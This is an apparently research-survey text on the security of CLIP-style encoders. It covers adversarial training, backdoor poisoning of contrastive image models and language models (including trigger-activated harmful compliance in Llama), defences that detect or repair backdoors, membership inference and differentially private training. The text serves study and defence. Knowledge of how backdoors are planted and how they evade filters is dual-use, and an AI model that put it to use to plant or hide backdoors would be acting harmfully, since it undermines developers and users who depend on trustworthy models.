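The main example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Contrastive training places the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. To classify an image, a developer embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding has the smallest angle to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

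The first robust version, TeCoA, used labels. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), its designers saw that standard adversarial training destroyed the match between images and texts. TeCoA therefore attacks and trains the image encoder on ImageNet using CLIP's own text embeddings $\psi(t_k)$ of the class names:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}} .$$

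Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two flaws in this loss. It considers only ImageNet's class names, so training may distort the embeddings of anything else. It also depends only on the direction of an embedding, so the length can drift, while many vision-language models that reuse CLIP's encoder also depend on the length. Their method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains the new one to give attacked images their original embeddings:

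$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The unaltered image is one of the permitted values of $z$, so a small loss also means that clean embeddings barely moved. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this protects zero-shot classification. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is within a distance of 1 from it, the cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 0.2, whether or not the text names an ImageNet class. Training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

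The table shows results for attacks of up to 4/255, the size used in training. It also includes CARE, a method from *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) that trains a TeCoA-like and a FARE-like encoder side by side and averages their weights. The last four rows come from LLaVA-1.5, which passes CLIP's embeddings to a language model. CIDEr scores captions by their similarity to human-written ones, and higher is better.

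| Test | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no attack | 74.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet, attacked | 0.0% | 44.3% | 33.3% | 47.1% |
| 13 other datasets, no attack | 73.1% | 54.2% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| 13 other datasets, attacked | 0.0% | 31.9% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| COCO captions (CIDEr), no attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 103.6 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr), attacked | 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.9 | 40.5 |
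| Questions about images, no attack | 74.5% | 63.2% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Questions about images, attacked | 0.0% | 31.7% | 30.5% | 34.8% |

TeCoA is better on the classes it trained on, while FARE preserves more of CLIP's ability elsewhere. FARE's small lead under attack on the 13 other datasets is not meaningful because it comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which both encoders score 50% without an attack, the same as guessing. Without PCAM, both average about 31% under attack. FARE is also weaker against attacks larger than those it trained on. When both methods trained with changes of up to 2/255 and faced 4/255, TeCoA kept 27.0% accuracy on the 13 datasets and FARE kept 20.5%.

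FARE did very well against attacks that force a chosen output. Schlarmann's team altered images so that LLaVA would repeat one of six texts, such as a link to a website or advice to sell stocks. With ordinary CLIP, the attack worked on all 25 images for every text. With FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255, the attack never worked, even after 10,000 steps of optimisation.

Several 2026 methods improve on both TeCoA and FARE. In an AutoAttack test on 15 datasets, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average of 43.9% for its best version, 37.6% for TeCoA and 37.2% for FARE. The method in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text in training and still has higher clean accuracy than FARE on almost every dataset reported. The encoders in that comparison were trained on captioned web images,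 which suggests that TeCoA's weakness comes more from its narrow list of class names than from its use of text.

### How far an encoder can move from CLIP

FARE's embeddings stay close to CLIP's, so LLaVA can use it without retraining. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this closeness also limits FARE's robustness. They attacked LLaVA with changes of up to 8/255. With FARE, the average captioning score on two datasets was 87.6 without an attack, 39.0 under a single attack and 13.0 under a stronger series of attacks. An encoder trained against attacks from the start, on web-scale pairs of images and texts, scored 41.6 under the stronger series and 96.1 without an attack, close to ordinary CLIP's 100.3.

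The better encoder was also adversarially trained on far more data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP. A smaller encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, with no tie to CLIP, scored only 7.3. Large-scale adversarial training on images with text therefore more likely caused the improvement, but it takes far more compute than FARE.

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on LLaVA as a whole. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this nearly halved the captioning score on clean images and produced no robustness. With the web-trained robust encoder frozen, it raised the score under the strongest attack from 41.6 to 43.5, but updating the encoder as well lowered that score to 35.1. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) does update the encoder in adversarial fine-tuning, but at a twentieth of the normal learning rate.

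On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model improved every encoder. This may be because those encoders were trained only on a small dataset, whereas further training of the web-scale encoder can overwrite features learned from far more data. The number of training steps also matters. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that robustness first improves along with accuracy, then declines as fine-tuning continues.

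### Attacking the encoder or the whole system

An encoder that resists attacks on its embeddings can still fail on downstream tasks. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) applied DeACL to DINO, a self-supervised image encoder, using ImageNet. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear layer for each task. One attack moved the embedding as far as possible without using the task. The other attacked the encoder and the linear layer together. Both could change the image by up to 8/255.

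| Task and encoder | No attack | Encoder attacked | Whole system attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, DeACL | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| STL-10, ordinary | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| STL-10, DeACL | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Outlining objects, ordinary | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Outlining objects, DeACL | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The scores for outlining objects measure overlap with the correct outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. DeACL also did little to protect a system that estimates distances in a scene.

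A simple example shows how the two attacks can differ so much. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, (0.2, 0), and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. If the second number is easiest to move, an attack on the encoder may produce (0.2, 1), which leaves the prediction unchanged. An attack on the whole system can change the prediction by moving the embedding to (−0.1, 0), less than a third as far. Training that shrinks the largest movements can therefore still allow smaller ones that change the prediction.

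Kowalczuk and colleagues blame the change of dataset. DeACL's original tests used only CIFAR-10, and the one clear improvement here was on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. The results for FARE show that robustness can carry over to a new dataset and task, since Schlarmann's team attacked whole systems too, though with smaller changes to the images. Attacking the encoder alone is a useful first test, but withstanding that attack is poor evidence that a finished product is safe.

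Most of these defences also lower accuracy on ordinary images, and the loss on some datasets can be much larger than the average. FARE reduced clean accuracy from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. Resistance to tiny pixel changes also does not imply resistance to other kinds of variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most tests with natural variation.

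Lei and colleagues try to avoid the loss by running three encoders, two trained against attacks and one trained only on clean local images, and relying on whichever are most confident. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.3% for an ordinary encoder. But their attacker prepares images using the public encoder and does not target the combined system. An attacker who knew about the combination could try to manipulate the confidence scores it depends on.

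## Backdoors in encoders trained without labels

Adversarial training protects an encoder from altered inputs, but it relies on the original encoder being sound. FARE, for example, trains a new encoder to reproduce the original's embeddings, so it cannot reveal whether someone tampered with the original. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes an encoder treat every image containing a chosen trigger as a picture of a banana. Any classifier later built on that encoder may inherit the backdoor.

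In supervised learning, the attacker can add the trigger to some training images and label them "banana". Without labels, the attacker has to find another way to move the embeddings of triggered images towards those of banana images.

### Captions, images and tampered encoders

CLIP's loss pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption, so an attacker can add a trigger to images, caption them as a chosen class such as bananas, and post them online for someone to collect as training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested this on a dataset of 3 million captioned images. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked 50% of the time. Three poisoned pairs were enough to make the model misclassify one particular picture as a chosen class in 40% of attempts. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed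 to poison about 1% of a supervised model's training data.

A caption still gives the attacker less control than a label. Training can match a picture of a dog to a caption about bananas by moving the picture's embedding, the caption's or both, but only moving the picture's embedding corrupts the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions so that moving one picture's embedding would be easier than moving every caption's. The attacker also doesn't control the classifier that developers add later, which may not assign the new embedding to the intended class.

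When there are no captions, the attacker can choose a trigger that survives the cropping and recolouring used in contrastive learning, so that it appears in both views of an image. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* that the encoder then learns the trigger as part of the image's meaning. If the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of bananas, the encoder learns to associate it with bananas. A reviewer who checks these pictures will find no false label or caption.

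The attacker can also skip the training data and publish a tampered encoder $\tilde f$ that imitates a sound encoder $f$ except when it sees the trigger $t$:

$$\tilde f(x)\approx f(x),\qquad \tilde f(x\oplus t)\approx f(x_{\text{target}}).$$

Here $x\oplus t$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $x_{\text{target}}$ is a picture of the target class. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) showed that such tampering can have little effect on ordinary performance. They fine-tuned OpenAI's public CLIP model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoor then worked on 94.6% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%, so a developer who tested the model on a standard benchmark would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

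### A fixed number of poisoned examples

Language models face a similar risk because developers train them on text from the public web. Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which made attacks on large models look impractical.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which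 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

The pattern also held when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined the result, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

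Experiments on images gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues put 1,500 poisoned pairs into datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs, and the backdoor worked on about 99% or more of triggered images each time. With only 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, it worked on 95.3%. Carlini and Terzis reached only 50% with 300 pairs, perhaps partly because they trained for 30 passes through the data, while Bansal's group trained for 64.

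There is therefore strong evidence that a small group can plant a backdoor in a language model, but less evidence that the backdoor would last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies of this question are inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours might need more poisoned examples.

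### Why supervised defences miss the trigger

Many supervised defences rely on the trigger being a shortcut. A model learns to associate a trigger patch with the label "banana" faster than it learns what bananas look like, so its loss on poisoned images falls unusually early. The poisoned images also tend to form a separate group within the banana class, because the model recognises them by the patch alone.

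Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that neither training loss nor embeddings reliably distinguish poisoned images from clean ones in contrastive learning. They poisoned 1% of the images in each of three datasets and trained encoders with three contrastive methods. The loss on poisoned images fell at about the same pace as on clean ones, and the embeddings of poisoned images overlapped with those of clean images from the target class.

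To measure this overlap, they took clean images of the target class and looked up the $k$ nearest neighbours of each one in a mixed set, which contained 800 images from every class and 800 poisoned ones. The entanglement ratio is the average share of poisoned images among these neighbours:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac1k\,\mathbb E_{x\,\in\,\text{target class}}\big[\text{number of poisoned images among the } k \text{ neighbours of } x\big].$$

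In supervised models, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images from any unrelated class. In one contrastive encoder trained on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbours, the same share as images from the target class.

This entanglement follows from how the attack works. The encoder has to recognise both the banana in a poisoned picture, which links the picture to other bananas, and the trigger, which links the poisoned pictures to one another. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the trigger patch. As the patch grew, the attack's success rate stayed at around 100% in supervised models. In encoders trained with SimCLR, a common contrastive method, it rose from 9.8% to 57.0% and then dropped to almost zero. A patch that is too large hides the banana, which removes the link to the target class.

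The encoder's responses to the trigger and to the image's content also develop together through its layers. When the researchers attached classifiers at four successive depths of an encoder, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and backdoor success from 15.2% to 86.4%. Removing the units that respond to the trigger therefore also removes useful ones. Fine-pruning, which deletes units that have low activations on clean images, disabled a supervised backdoor after about 240 deletions, but the backdoor in the contrastive encoder lasted until almost every unit in the layer had been deleted.

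Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the images whose loss falls fastest. When it isolated 1% of the training data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training, where random selection would have caught 1%.

Other results depended more on the type of trigger. SCAn, which looks for a class whose features form two groups, caught 68.0% of supervised poisons and 28.0% of contrastive ones when the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the image's frequencies. With a visible patch, the figures were 85.5% and 76.7%. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, missed the frequency pattern in the supervised model as well, so the lack of labels explains only part of these failures.

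### Filtering the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for other signs. Li and colleagues noticed that triggered images lie much closer together than clean images of any class, even though they mix with the target class. They trained an encoder on the poisoned data, removed the densest clusters of embeddings and trained again. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for two settings of the clustering method. The number of poisoned images left is calculated from the dataset's 50,000 training images.

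| Data poisoned | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Poisons left | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 10.2% | about 17 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 80.1% | 0.4% | about 100 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 98.8% | 9.8% | about 30 | 19.9% |
| 5% | 97.8% | 0.4% | about 55 | 59.8% |

A success rate of 13.3% is close to harmless here, since a one-pixel patch that had hardly any effect scored about 10%. But the filter has to remove almost every poison. In the last row it removed 97.8% of them, and the roughly 55 that remained were enough for a 59.8% success rate. A slower clustering method found 99.6% of the poisons with no false alarms when 1% of the data was poisoned, but it took 1.5 hours instead of ten seconds on a dataset 8,000 times smaller than CLIP's original training set.

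Bansal and colleagues had the same difficulty with captioned images. When the trigger was a visible patch, ABL found 64.7% of their 1,500 poisoned pairs. It missed about 530, and the backdoor still worked on 99.9% of triggered images. When the attacker used real banana pictures with their true captions, ABL found only 3 of the 1,500.

### Repairing the encoder

Most developers download an encoder without its training data. If they have the weights, they can try to repair it. Li and colleagues tested a pruning method that needs no data, because it calculates from the weights how strongly each channel of the network could amplify a small change in its input. It removes every channel whose value exceeds

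$$\mu+u\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the layer. With $u=2.4$, backdoor success fell to 14.3% while accuracy stayed at 80.4%. The difficulty is choosing $u$. Values between 1.8 and 6.5 worked for a supervised model, but only values between 2.2 and 3.0 for the contrastive one. Li's group chose $u$ from the point where accuracy began to drop sharply, so in practice the defender does need some labelled test images.

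CleanCLIP, the method by Bansal and colleagues, fine-tunes the whole model on clean pairs. Since the attack works by tying a trigger in the image to a word in the caption, the method adds a loss that trains each encoder separately:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{SS}}.$$

The first term is CLIP's usual loss. The second matches each image only to an altered copy of itself, and each caption only to a reworded copy. The table shows the results for a visible patch. Clean accuracy is low throughout because the model was trained on only 3 million pairs.

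| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 99.9% |
| Usual CLIP loss only | 18.5% | 99.8% |
| Separate losses only | 13.1% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Class labels, image encoder only | 40.9% | 0.0% |

The separate losses remove the backdoor, and the usual loss preserves the match between images and captions. Timing also matters, because when Bansal and colleagues used both kinds of loss during the original training on poisoned data, three of the four backdoors they tested still worked.

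CleanCLIP used 100,000 image-text pairs known to be clean. With 10,000 pairs, the patch still worked on 53.0% of triggered images. On the tampered public CLIP model, 250,000 clean pairs reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Bansal and colleagues left the study of attacks designed to survive CleanCLIP to future work.

Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50 labelled images per class worked best, as the last row of the table shows. It removed the backdoor and more than doubled accuracy, but it requires updating the encoder. Li and colleagues trained only a new classifier on top of a poisoned encoder, which they had pretrained on a different dataset. The classifier's accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. Developers who freeze the encoder to save computation therefore keep the backdoor.

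Zhou and colleagues trained a new model on clean unlabelled images, with the poisoned model as its teacher. This recovered much of the model's ability to group images but did not fully remove the trigger's effect.

### Asking other encoders for a second opinion

Many companies offer encoders as online services, so users see neither the training data nor the weights. They can still compare the service's embeddings with those of other encoders. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large encoders come to represent the world in similar ways even when different groups train them independently. If a suspect encoder places a picture close to pictures of bananas, while trusted encoders place it close to pictures of dogs, somebody may have tampered with the suspect encoder.

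Embeddings from different encoders have different lengths and axes, so nobody can compare them directly. The method works as follows:

1. The defender runs the same clean images through the suspect encoder and $K$ trusted references. The default references are DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, which are both public.
2. A small transformer network converts the embeddings into comparable vectors, $h^s$ for the suspect encoder and $h^{r_k}$ for reference $k$.
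3. The "platonic energy" $E$ measures how badly they match:
$$-E=\alpha\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h^s,h^{r_k})+\beta .$$
4. Training adjusts the network and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ until $E$ is low when all the embeddings come from the same image and high when the suspect's embedding comes from a different image.
5. In use, the defender flags any image with a high $E$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is −5. A clean dog picture with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 has an energy of −3.5. If the trigger makes the suspect encoder treat the picture as a banana, the cosines might drop to 0.1 and 0.2, which raises the energy to 3.5. The defender doesn't need labels or examples of the trigger.

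Chen and colleagues proved that, for the ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least as large as the information that the suspect encoder shares with the references. However, the proof covers only embeddings of randomly exchanged images, not the much smaller mismatch that an attacker causes by making one breed of dog look like another.

A second version of the method both flags and repairs embeddings. It trains a network to reconstruct the suspect encoder's clean embedding from a noisy copy and the references. When a triggered image arrives, the network replaces its embedding with one consistent with the references.

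The tests covered nine backdoor attacks and five evasion attacks. Across seven backdoors in an image-only encoder, repair reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 77.5%. Repair completely disabled the two backdoors in CLIP, where accuracy on triggered images was 54.8%. Under the evasion attacks, which are not the method's main target, accuracy averaged 63.7%.

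Results varied between attacks. In a further test, the Noisy Alignment attack still worked on 18.2% of triggered images after repair. Training the detection and repair versions together cut this to 4.2%.

The defence depends on clean references, and Chen and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the method and corrupted some of four reference encoders:

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered images | Backdoor success |
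|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Corrupting the SigLIP2 reference alone did more harm than corrupting AIMv2 and VLM2Vec together, so adding references does not guarantee safety if the network relies mostly on one of them. Corrupting a widely used public encoder would be difficult, but doing so would weaken every system that relies on it. This test also does not address an easier attack, in which someone trains the tampered encoder to keep the energy low or adjusts each triggered image to mislead both the suspect encoder and the references.

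### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, use a different check for the same situation. (The two papers have the same first author.) They fine-tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding $f(x)$. If the encoder treats a triggered dog as a banana, the generator should draw a banana. A reference encoder $\phi$, usually DINOv2, then compares the drawing $g(f(x))$ with the original:

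$$s(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(g(f(x)))\big).$$

A low similarity score suggests a backdoor. The score has to compare images by meaning, because an embedding discards most details of layout and viewpoint. On one CLIP backdoor, DINOv2 similarity separated clean from triggered images with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.735 for pixel distance.

DEFUSE's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on seven attacks. A detector based on the density of embeddings also scored 0.96 on the CLIP backdoor but only 0.47 to 0.79 on the others. The dense clusters that Li's filter relies on are therefore not a general sign of a backdoor. One of the attacks, DRUPE, spreads out the embeddings of triggered images to avoid detection, and DEFUSE scored 0.81 on it.

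These scores are less impressive when triggers are rare, because more of the warnings are then false. On one image-only backdoor, DEFUSE found 85.2% of the triggered images, and 81.0% of the images it flagged were triggered. If half of the test images carried a trigger, these figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 images with 100 triggers, the same error rates would give 85 correct warnings and nearly 2,000 false ones. In a test where only 1% of a dataset was poisoned and each defence could discard up to 10% of it, DEFUSE filtered only the CLIP backdoor effectively.

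DEFUSE is also weaker than the Platonic defence at repair. Replacing triggered images with redrawn ones cut the success rates of two CLIP backdoors to 8.0% and 0.0%, but the model then classified only 22.0% and 28.4% of these images correctly. The Platonic defence averaged 54.8% accuracy on CLIP backdoors, though with a different version of CLIP. It can keep much of the information in the trusted embeddings, whereas DEFUSE has to redraw the whole image.

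In one test of DEFUSE, the attacker optimised images against its score, using PGD to change each triggered image by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps so that DINOv2 would represent the original and the drawing similarly. This lowered the AUC to 0.78 on 50 images. Adding random noise to the altered images before the check raised the AUC to 0.90, but the attacker had not prepared for that noise. The tests of graph defences showed that a repair of this kind needs another round of attacks. A different adaptive attack, which put up to 30,000 triggered images into the generator's training data, had little effect on DEFUSE.

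Li's filter and pruning method were not tested against attacks designed to evade them. So there is stronger evidence that all these defences work against existing backdoors than against an attacker who has studied the defence.

### Encoders that many clients train

Federated learning makes these defences harder to use because the server has no records to filter. Robust aggregation is an unreliable substitute, since malicious updates can look ordinary and honest clients can send unusual ones. Kuniyilh and Machacy list BAGEL among the backdoor attacks on federated contrastive learning.

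EmInspector, a defence from 2024, therefore has the server inspect embeddings instead of updates. The server can run each client's encoder on the same few images and compare the results. A backdoor changes how an encoder embeds images, so this comparison focuses on that behaviour and ignores the many differences between weights that don't affect the embeddings. But, like robust aggregation, EmInspector conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server must see each client's model.

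A check like the Platonic defence could work with secure aggregation, because it needs only the finished encoder. It could not identify the malicious client, and it would need trusted encoders that handle the same kind of data well. A hospital consortium's encoder may represent tissue slides differently from public encoders trained mainly on web images, even if nobody has tampered with it.

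## Memorisation and private training without labels

Encoders memorise details of ordinary training images, and someone who can only query an encoder may be able to detect this. Many membership inference attacks examine a classifier's class probabilities. An encoder does not output these, so attackers look at how its embeddings relate to one another.

### Unusually similar embeddings

Contrastive training pulls altered copies of an image together. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, reasoned that an overfitted encoder does this better for its training images than for new ones. Their attack tests an image in three steps:

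1. The attacker makes 10 copies of the image by random cropping, recolouring and similar changes, and asks the encoder $f$ for their embeddings.
2. The attacker computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 45 numbers:
$$M(x)=\{\cos(f(x^i),f(x^j)) : 1\le i<j\le 10\}.$$
3. A small classifier predicts from these numbers whether the image was in the training set.

The attacker needs examples with known answers to train this classifier, so they train a separate "shadow" encoder on half of another dataset and know which images that encoder has seen.

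Each target encoder had trained on 10,000 images, and half of the images used to test the attack came from that training set, so guessing would score 50%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the attack was 96.5% accurate when the attacker knew the type of training data, the network's architecture and the training algorithm. It was still 88.7% accurate when the attacker knew none of these. Larger training sets made the attack less accurate, because the encoder overfitted less.

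Liu and colleagues also report 66 to 75% accuracy on OpenAI's CLIP, but this is weak evidence. CLIP's training set is not public, so they treated 1,000 images from a web search as likely members. To get images that were certainly not members, they joined pairs of other images. Two random crops of such a composite can show unrelated scenes, so their embeddings may differ even if CLIP has memorised nothing.

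Some defences for classifiers round the confidence scores, add noise to them or show only the winning class. These don't apply to an encoder, which outputs embeddings instead of confidence scores. When Liu and colleagues gave raw embeddings to a membership inference attack designed for confidence scores, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The membership signal is in the similarities between embeddings, which later classifiers also rely on, so distorting the embeddings enough to hide membership would probably make them less useful. Stopping training early reduced the accuracy of both membership inference and the classifiers built on the encoder.

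### Guessing an object from its background

An encoder may also reveal what a training image showed. For example, training on random crops of a photograph of a black swan on a lake may tie one patch of water to that swan, so that someone with only the patch can recover the swan. However, an encoder could also link any patch of water to waterbirds in general, because the two often occur together.

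Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, designed a test that separates memorisation from this kind of correlation:

1. They split ImageNet's training images into sets A and B and a public set, and trained one encoder on A and another on B in the same way.
2. From an image in A, they cut the largest crop that contained no part of the main object.
3. They embedded the crop with encoder A, found the public images with the closest embeddings, and took the most common class among them as the guess.
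4. They repeated the third step with encoder B, which had never seen the image.

If both encoders retrieve the correct object, correlation is enough to explain the result. If only encoder A does, it has probably memorised the image. For one picture of a dam, the crop showed concrete, and both encoders retrieved dams. For another, the crop showed only water, and encoder A retrieved dams while encoder B retrieved things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines.

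Most of the tests used VICReg, a self-supervised method that also matches altered views of an image. After 1,000 passes through the data, encoder A guessed correctly and encoder B incorrectly for more than 15% of the images. The reverse was true for fewer than 5%, which Meehan and colleagues attribute to chance. They subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that encoder A had memorised at least 10% of its training set. On the 1% of images where the retrieved neighbours agreed most, encoder A was right nearly 95% of the time. It could also distinguish European from American badgers, although ImageNet gives both the same label.

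The "déjà vu score" is the gap in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% of images where each is most confident. It was above 30 points for VICReg and the related method Barlow Twins, 10.0 for SimCLR, 8.9 for a supervised model and 8.0 for BYOL, which trains without negatives. SimCLR and Barlow Twins produced almost equally accurate classifiers despite their different scores, so a developer cannot judge memorisation from classifier accuracy.

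Longer training made memorisation much worse. VICReg's memorisation score tripled between 250 and 1,000 passes, while a standard check for overfitting changed by only a few points. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images had almost no effect on the score, which differs from the result for EncoderMI. Neither study directly measured memorisation in an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of images.

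The test is better evidence of memorisation than of a practical attack, because the attacker needs the exact pixels of part of a training image. The scores also come from the output of a small final network that developers usually discard after training. Discarding it reduced the scores considerably, but Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images.

### Why clipping each example is not enough

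Comparing encoders A and B shows roughly how leaving an image out of training changes the encoder, and differential privacy limits that change. But DP-SGD assumes that each record affects only its own gradient, which is not true with a contrastive loss. In a batch of $B$ matching pairs, each example appears in its own loss term and, as a negative, in the denominators of the other $B-1$ terms.

In the earlier example with embeddings on a dial, the loss was 0.32 with one view at 0°, its partner at 10° and another picture at 60°. Adding a picture at 20° raises the loss to 0.83, although the other three embeddings have not moved.

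Replacing one example can therefore change its own gradient and up to $B-1$ others. Each clipped gradient can change by up to $2C$, so the sum can change by up to $2BC$, compared with $2C$ for an ordinary loss. Adding an example instead can change $B$ existing gradients and adds one new gradient. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting bound as $(2B+1)C$.

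With a batch of 2,048, that is $4{,}097C$, while the sum of all the clipped gradients has a norm of at most $2{,}048C$. Enlarging the batch does not help, because the noise grows as fast as the largest possible signal. Graphs cause a similar problem because each node can affect its neighbours' gradients, but in a contrastive batch each example can affect the gradients of all the others.

### Bounding the coupled gradient

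A simple solution, used in DP-CLIP, is to clip the gradient of the whole batch once. The sensitivity is then only $2C$, but the norm of the clipped gradient cannot exceed $C$, however many examples the batch contains.

Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2023), in *Differentially Private Optimization for Non-Decomposable Objective Functions*, clip smaller pieces. If the loss's temperature $\tau$ is 1, the chain rule splits the batch gradient into one piece for each pair of examples:

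$$\nabla L=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\big(p_{ij}-\mathbf 1[i=j]\big)\,\nabla s_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between example $i$ and the partner of example $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the share of example $j$ in the denominator for example $i$, and $\mathbf 1[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same and 0 otherwise. Their method, Logit-DP, clips each $\nabla s_{ij}$ to length $C$. In a large batch, one example makes up only a small share of every denominator, roughly in proportion to $1/B$. Its effects on the $B-1$ other examples therefore add up to a constant, and the sensitivity is at most

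$$2\left(1+\frac{(B-2)\,e^2}{e^2+B-1}\right)C .$$

This stays below $16.8C$ for any batch size, but the constant depends strongly on the temperature. With $\tau=0.5$, the same argument gives about $222C$ for large batches.

At $\varepsilon=5$, a ResNet18 encoder trained with Logit-DP on CIFAR-10 reached 73% of its non-private counterpart's accuracy, compared with 60% when the whole batch's gradient was clipped at once. On a much smaller network, the two methods did about equally well. The ResNet18 percentages make both methods look better than they are, because the models trained for only two passes through the data and the non-private one was probably far from its best accuracy. Logit-DP also has to handle $B^2$ gradients for a batch of $B$ examples, or 100 million for a batch of 10,000.

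Li and colleagues changed the loss as well as the clipping. Their method, DP-GCL, randomly divides each batch into groups of about 16 and compares examples only within their group. It then clips each group's gradient to norm $C$ and sums them. Each example affects only one group, so the sensitivity is $2C$, while the sum over $K$ groups can have norm up to $KC$. A batch of 2,048 has 128 groups, so its summed gradient can be up to 128 times as large as with DP-CLIP for the same noise.

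The drawback is that each example is compared with about 15 others instead of 2,047. Larger groups gave better encoders without privacy noise, but groups of 4 to 16 worked best with it. The grouping must also be random. If the algorithm grouped similar images together, adding one image could move others between groups and invalidate the privacy proof.

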